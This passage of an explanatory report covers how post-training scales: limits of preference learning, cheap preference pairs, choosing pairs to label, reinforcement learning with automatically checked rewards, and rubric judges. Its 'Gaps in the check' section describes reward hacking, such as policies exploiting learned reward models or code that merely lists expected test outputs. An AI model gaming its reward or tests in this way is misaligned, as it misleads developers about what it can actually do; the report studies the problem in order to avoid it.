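| Quality on question 3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Total quality | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Comparisons won | 4 | 2 | 3 |

C is the best choice because it never fails, although it doesn't come first on any question. Standard RLHF would choose A because it wins the most comparisons. A beats C narrowly on two questions and loses to it badly on one, but the comparisons don't show by how much each answer wins. More labels would only confirm the same order.

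Zhao and colleagues extend this to any pre-trained model and any way of learning from comparisons. For a model with *S* strategies, there is always some goal for which the best achievable policy is better than the learned one by a factor that grows at least as fast as √*S*. The proof uses voting theory, with questions as voters and strategies as candidates.

This result is compatible with the square-root-logarithm law. In Aouad and colleagues' setting, a policy picks an answer for each prompt separately, so it only has to identify the highest-ranked answer. How much better one answer is than another starts to matter when a model must use the same strategy for questions it can't distinguish.

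How much the argument matters in practice depends on its assumptions:

- **Fixed strategies.** Zhao and colleagues cite growing evidence that post-training mostly strengthens abilities a model already has, but they acknowledge that researchers still debate how it works. The problem also shrinks if the model gets better at matching strategies to questions.
- **The worst case.** The theorem proves that a bad goal exists for every model, not that developers often choose one.
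- **Labels that reveal only order.** Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters disagree more often about answers of similar quality, so the rate of disagreement shows how large a difference is. Earlier work used this to prove that preference learning can succeed. Zhao's team replies that nobody can check whether real raters follow the formula, and proves that a variant of it still leads to failure.
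- **No other information.** A small number of ratings on a numerical scale, growing only as the square of log *S*, is enough to keep the shortfall within a constant factor.

The last point suggests the easiest solution. Raters for Llama 2 and HelpSteer2-Preference already gave ratings of this kind. These ratings are noisier than the theory assumes, but they contain some of the missing information.

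Zhao and colleagues think the problem is worst for reasoning, where a careful strategy such as going back to check earlier steps often wastes time but sometimes prevents an error. They selected 50 questions and two correct answers to each, one that backtracked and one that didn't. An AI model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, preferred the direct answer in a large majority of cases, whether its instructions were detailed or minimal.

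The test shows how a preference for tidy answers could discourage a useful habit, but it is small and involves no human raters or training. When both answers are correct, a reader may be right to prefer the shorter one. A developer could reduce the problem by telling raters not to penalise backtracking, but would have to know in advance which habits are valuable, and those habits are supposed to emerge from outcome-based training.

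### Few examples, or cheap pairs?

If more data brings so little, a small amount of good data may be enough. The best-known evidence is Meta's LIMA (2023), a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. People judged its answers to be as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons and preferred GPT-4's in the rest. LIMA showed that a strong pre-trained model needs few demonstrations to learn the style of a helpful assistant. But the researchers used no preference data, so LIMA is only weak evidence about whether more of it helps.

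In 2025, Geng and colleagues proposed the delta learning hypothesis, which holds that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if neither is better than what the model could write itself. A developer can therefore make preference pairs more cheaply, without a judge, by having a larger and a smaller model answer each prompt and always marking the larger model's answer as better. The developers of Olmo 3 used such pairs alongside pairs chosen by an AI judge, and found that the two kinds complemented each other.

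The approach has a weakness that more data can't fix. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) point out that two fixed models also differ in style. Suppose the larger model uses headings in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 20%. Headings alone then predict the label correctly 80% of the time, and the policy can lower its loss by learning to write headings. More pairs from the same two models reinforce the mistake.

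Researchers tested this by rebuilding the preference dataset of a small Olmo 2 model with answers from only one pair of models at a time. The original dataset, which had answers from many models judged by an AI, had raised the model's average on four tests by 4.8 points. The single-pair versions lowered it by 0.1 points on average. For two of the pairs, a simple classifier that used only formatting was very good at distinguishing preferred from rejected answers to school mathematics problems, and for one pair it was perfect.

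The original dataset had both more varied answers and a judge, so this comparison can't show which mattered more. Curci and colleagues therefore tried nine models without a judge, ranking the models by their test results instead. The resulting data beat the average single pair for three of the four policies they trained but fell well short of the original dataset. Variety seems to explain part of the difference, and the judge probably explains much of the rest. The policies had at most 8 billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently.

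### Which pairs are worth labelling?

A developer who pays for human labels can also choose more carefully which pairs to label. Sixteen answers to one prompt form 120 possible pairs, and generating the answers costs far less than paying people to judge every pair. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, calculate which pairs would most improve the final DPO policy. A pair is useful if its label would resolve uncertainty about which answers the policy should favour. Comparing two nearly identical letters, for instance, may reveal very little.

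They prove upper and lower limits on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one, and show that the choice of pairs affects both limits through the same mathematical quantity. In experiments on film reviews and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, their method of choosing pairs needed fewer labels than common methods. Like most work on preferences, the theory relies on the uncertain assumption that raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

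Better selection may not change the long-run trend. The upper bound that Aouad and colleagues proved holds for any set of pairs chosen before the labels are collected, as these are. If answers varied independently, no such choice could beat the square root of log *M*. But Han and colleagues assume that answers share features, so one label carries information about many answers, as it would for a real reward model. Whether preference data can scale better than the law suggests therefore depends largely on how much a model can learn from a well-chosen label about answers that nobody has compared.

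## Does reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards scale?

Reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards does scale within the range researchers have tested, which is mostly mathematics. A model solves more problems as developers add training compute, and its early results predict the curve of improvement fairly well. But each further gain takes many times more compute, and nobody can yet tell from the curves how high the scores will go.

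A program computes a checked reward, for example by comparing a model's final answer with the known answer or running the model's code on test cases. Nobody has to judge each answer, which removes the main expense of preference data.

### One problem, step by step

Suppose the question is what the multiples of 7 between 1 and 100 add up to. The answer is 735. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek's reasoning models, training on this question goes as follows:

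1. The policy writes 16 answers, each with its own working and a final number in a box.
2. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if the number is 735 and 0 if it isn't. Suppose four are right.
3. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1.73 for a right answer and −0.58 for a wrong one.
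4. Training makes the tokens of the right answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable, in proportion to these numbers. A cap on the size of each change and a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the policy keep the update small.

Correct answers are reinforced more strongly when they are rare. If only one answer in 16 were right, it would get +3.87. If all 16 were right, or all wrong, every answer would get zero and the policy would learn nothing from the question.

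A person still has to supply the correct answer to each problem, but only once. A program can then use it to check any number of attempts by any later model, whereas a preference label applies to one pair of answers.

### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes this approach in detail. DeepSeek took the pre-trained base of DeepSeek-V3 and trained it without worked solutions, using only two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required markers. During training, the score of the resulting model, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest in which every answer is a number. Combining 16 attempts at each problem raised the score to 86.7%.

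The run had 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question, for a total of 5.3 million answers. That is almost four times the number of comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2, and no person had to judge the answers. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the run's compute at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used to pre-train the model.

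R1-Zero's improvement came partly from longer answers, which use more computation, and partly from more training. Its answers lengthened throughout training, and both its score and its answer length jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum to 65,536 tokens.

### Three curves and the next tenfold increase

Researchers describe the results of such training with three kinds of curve. Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of problems, and 50% after ten times more reinforcement learning. All three curves can pass through those two points, but they predict different results from there:

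| Curve | Effect of each tenfold increase | 10 times more | 100 times more | 1,000 times more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear law | Adds the same number of points | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Power law in the error rate | Removes the same share of the remaining errors | 58% | 65% | 71% |
| S-curve from 20% to a ceiling of 61% | Adds less and less after the midpoint | 56% | 59% | 60% |

A log-linear law must eventually fail because it would take the score past 100%. A power law in the error rate approaches 100% more and more slowly, while an S-curve can level off far below it. The three forecasts are only 4 points apart after the next tenfold increase, so a researcher needs precise measurements or a very long run to tell which is right.

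### What the training runs found

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. They tested them on 500 problems that they had held back, and found

log(error) = −*k* × log(compute) + *E*, with *k* = *K* / (1 + *N*₀/*N*)

Here *E* is a constant for each model size and *k* is the rate of improvement. They call the relationship log-linear, but in the table's terms it is a power law in the error rate. The rate *k* grows with the number of parameters, *N*, but never exceeds *K*, and a model with *N*₀ parameters has half the maximum rate. Beyond 32 billion parameters, *k* grew much more slowly. At equal compute, the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 72-billion one at first, because each of its training steps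 took less compute and it could take more of them.

The researchers fitted the law to Qwen models of up to 32 billion parameters, and it closely predicted the results of the largest Qwen model. The same equation also fitted Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, although the largest Llama solved only about 50% of the held-back problems, compared with about 59% for the largest Qwen. The form of the law is therefore not unique to Qwen, but both tests used mathematics and the same training method.

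Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters, and fitted an S-curve:

share solved = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*)

- *R*₀ is the share of problems the model solves at the start.
- *A* is the ceiling, which the model would approach with unlimited compute.
- *C*_mid is the compute at which it has made half the possible gain.
- *B* sets how steeply the curve rises.

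They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and its forecast closely matched the results up to 100,000. This is a real test, but it covers only a doubling of compute, whereas OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss covered a 10,000-fold increase.

The study also gives unusually direct evidence on how training methods affect the ceiling. Doing the final layer's arithmetic at higher precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. If those ceilings are right, no amount of compute would have made up for the less precise arithmetic. Some methods that looked best in short runs had lower ceilings than the alternatives. Once the researchers combined their improvements, though, removing any single one barely changed the ceiling and mainly made training less efficient. A larger mixture-of-experts model also outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model while using one-sixth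 as much reinforcement-learning compute.

A curve that fits early training well may not predict later results. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 200 steps, fitted both a log-linear law and an S-curve, and then continued training to step 350. Over the first 200 steps, the two curves were often almost indistinguishable, and both explained over 99% of the variation on average. After step 200, a run on 48,000 mathematics problems stayed closer to the log-linear law, while a second run, which added 5,000 coding problems, levelled off like an S-curve. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning.

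Reinforcement learning may not follow a simple scaling law in every setting. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that, in the game Craftax, the best achievable results did not follow one log-linear law throughout training. The paper argues that scaling laws don't exist for arbitrary environments. Playing a game is very different from answering mathematics questions, but the finding is more relevant to language models as developers move towards tasks that take many steps.

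### How pre-training sets the starting point

How much reinforcement learning helps also depends on the model it starts from. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where a program can check every move and small models play well enough to be informative. They pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on lines of possible moves, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles.

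Models with a lower pre-training loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning. At the largest training budgets, ranking the models by loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by puzzles solved. Models that had trained on more games also improved faster. As total compute grew, the best share to use for reinforcement learning rose, for instance from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. In a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, lower pre-training loss and more training text were also linked to better results from reinforcement learning. That model is small by current standards, but the result suggests that pre-training and reinforcement learning make each other more effective.

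One prominent view, according to *Primitives and Paths* (2026), is that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's rare successes more frequent. The evidence is that a base model without this training often catches up if it gets enough attempts. Cheng and colleagues often found, especially in mathematics, that the trained model was right more often on its first attempt than the base model but solved fewer problems within 1,024 attempts. On a planning puzzle that the base model almost never solved, however, training raised the first-attempt score from 3.8% to 9.9% and the score within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

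The chess study provides evidence of both effects. On easy puzzles, training mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes raised the probability of a correct move that had started below 5%, and sometimes that of a wrong move instead. Even a large gain in first-attempt accuracy may therefore come mainly from abilities the model acquired in pre-training.

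### Amodei and Ord on the returns

In his interview with Patel in February 2026, Amodei claimed that Anthropic was seeing "the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training". He pointed to other companies' reports that scores in mathematics contests rise log-linearly with training time, and said Anthropic sees the same pattern on a wide variety of tasks. Patel had suggested that no scaling law for reinforcement learning was publicly known, although the studies by Tan's and Khatri's teams were already public. Those studies support Amodei on mathematics, but the published evidence for other subjects is weaker, as Cheng's results show.

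The Oxford researcher Toby Ord had drawn a much gloomier conclusion from similar curves in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published in October 2025. Charts from OpenAI's launch of o1, its first reasoning model, show that 100 times more reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, while letting the model think for 100 times longer raised it from about 20% to 80%. Since the reinforcement learning line is half as steep, Ord calculated that reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times more compute to match the rise from longer thinking. A later OpenAI chart, for o3, fits his estimate, showing that the score rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

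He then compared this with pre-training, in which each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more compute. By earlier estimates, getting the same gain from thinking takes 1,000 times more of it. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as thinking does, the same gain would take a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

Developers could ignore such poor returns while reinforcement learning was a small part of the cost of training. If it costs 1% as much as pre-training, using ten times as much raises the total cost by about 9%. If it costs as much as pre-training, as a chart from xAI suggested it did for Grok 4, using ten times as much multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord expected that developers could afford perhaps one more tenfold increase.

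Ord's explanation is that reinforcement learning yields very little information. The policy learns only whether a 10,000-token answer was right, which is at most 1 bit. Pre-training on the same length of text would provide about 28,000 bits at the human score of 0.7 bits per character. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord estimated that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pre-training.

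Counting bits exaggerates the difficulty, because most of the information in web text has nothing to do with solving problems. The correctness checks on R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers contained less than 0.7 megabytes of information, yet its AIME score rose fivefold. The most likely reason is that the base model needed only a little information from the rewards to use what it had already learned.

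The slopes are a stronger argument, but they come from a few OpenAI charts, mostly of results on one contest, and the company had removed the compute figures from the o1 charts. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the data on reinforcement learning thin and says that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast. Khatri's results also show that a better training recipe can change the curve.

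Amodei and Ord disagree more about the value of this scaling than about the shape of the curve. A log-linear rise is predictable, as Amodei claims, but each equal gain requires ten times as much compute as the last, as Ord objects. Models have improved greatly since October 2025, but OpenAI has not published how much of Astra's improvement came from reinforcement learning, so its scores can't settle the dispute.

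### Tasks become the scarce input

The supply of suitable tasks, rather than human labels, now limits this kind of training. A suitable task has a reliable check, and the model sometimes solves it and sometimes fails. As the model improves, more of its old problems become too easy to learn from. Khatri and colleagues therefore dropped any problem that the model had solved in at least 90% of its attempts, which raised the ceiling on its performance.

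More problems of the same kind may not be the most urgent need. Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed and found that repeating a smaller set of problems up to 25 times did no significant harm, although 100 repetitions caused overfitting. Pre-training text starts to lose value after about four passes. One likely reason for the difference is that the model writes new answers each time it returns to a problem, so it isn't memorising a fixed text.

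Gains in one subject often did not carry over to others. Tan's models improved on other mathematics tests, from school exercises to AIME, but gained little in programming or science, and the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles. When Cheng's team added the 5,000 coding problems, coding improved, but performance on many other tasks did not.

Developers therefore build training environments, each with a task, the software needed to attempt it, and a way to check the result. Patel mentioned companies that seem to teach models to use particular programs, such as the messaging service Slack. Amodei replied that the aim is not to cover every skill. He expects broad training to generalise, as it did in pre-training.

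Some companies now sell training environments. Labelbox, a sponsor of the interview, sells training tasks designed with subject experts and keeps adjusting their difficulty. Developers who use such services still pay for human expertise, but the experts help design tasks that a model can attempt many times instead of judging one pair of answers.

### Rubrics for open-ended work

No program can tell whether a condolence letter is good. A rubric breaks that judgement into smaller questions, and a language model acting as judge answers yes or no to each. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, describe the usual formula:

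reward = total weight of the criteria met / total of the positive weights

A rubric for the letter might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the dead person by name | 3 | Yes |
| Offers specific help | 2 | Yes |
| Is shorter than 200 words | 1 | No |
| Claims that everything happens for a reason | −2 | Yes |

The letter scores (3 + 2 − 2) / 6 = 0.5. As with the mathematics problem, somebody writes the rubric once, and the judge can then apply it to any number of letters.

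Plesner and colleagues, most of whom work at Handshake AI, tested how good the judge has to be. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions, using up to twelve judges, and then had three more expensive models score the results. Gemma 4 26B, a small open model, was among the best judges for training. On a sample of medical tasks, it cost $0.45 per 1,000 tasks, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the three models that scored the results.

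Agreement with the reference models did not reliably identify the best judge. A Qwen model trained with Grok 4.20 as the judge scored 0.46 on the medical questions, while one trained with GPT oss 20B scored 0.37, although GPT oss 20B had agreed with the references more often. The smallest Qwen model ended up worse than before training when the judge was LFM2 24B, which agreed with the references least.

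Cheap judges make rubrics practical on a large scale, but this study doesn't show that answers keep improving as developers add rubrics or compute. Its final scores also came from language models. Two human experts found no errors in 50 of Claude's medical verdicts, which is reassuring, but the sample is small. Training on rubrics again rewards a policy for scoring well with another model, so over-optimisation remains a danger.

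### Gaps in the check

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing what the developer wanted. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for R1-Zero because it had seen policies exploit them in large training runs. A program that checks answers is harder to exploit, but *What Broke & Why* (2026) adds the condition that the check has to measure the real goal.

An automatically checked reward often measures only part of the intended skill. A model can reach the correct answer by a faulty method and still earn the full reward. If a coding task has three test cases, a program that just lists the three expected outputs will pass. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which judging the reasoning, rather than the final answer alone, changed the comparison between trained and untrained models.

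Qualities that the check ignores can also get worse. R1-Zero occasionally mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and its answers were hard to read, because neither affected its reward. For the full R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for using one language, which made the reasoning easier to follow but slightly lowered performance. The longer a model trains, the more likely it is to develop problems that the check misses, so the check has to improve as compute grows.

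### What this says about preference data

The scaling curves for checked rewards show what happens when a developer trains a policy for longer against a fixed check. They are not evidence that preference data scales, because collecting more preference pairs changes the reward model itself, and none of these studies varied the number of pairs.

DeepSeek trained R1 with both checked rewards and learned preference rewards. For helpfulness, it trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses labelled by DeepSeek-V3, which judged each pair four times with the responses in random order. DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner. The final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400, because training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking. By contrast, it had trained R1-Zero on checked rewards for 10,400 steps.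 This suggests that a model can be optimised much further against a check than against a learned reward model without reward hacking, but it doesn't show whether 6 million preference pairs would have worked better than 66,000.

Training with automatically checked rewards might also improve performance on tasks that can't be checked this way. Amodei told Patel that he was almost sure it would, because Anthropic already sees substantial generalisation from checkable tasks to the others. The published tests are less encouraging. After Cheng's Qwen and Gemma models were trained on the same mathematics problems, their scores moved in opposite directions on many other tasks. Tan's tests outside mathematics also had known answers, so they provide little evidence about tasks without them, such as writing a condolence letter.
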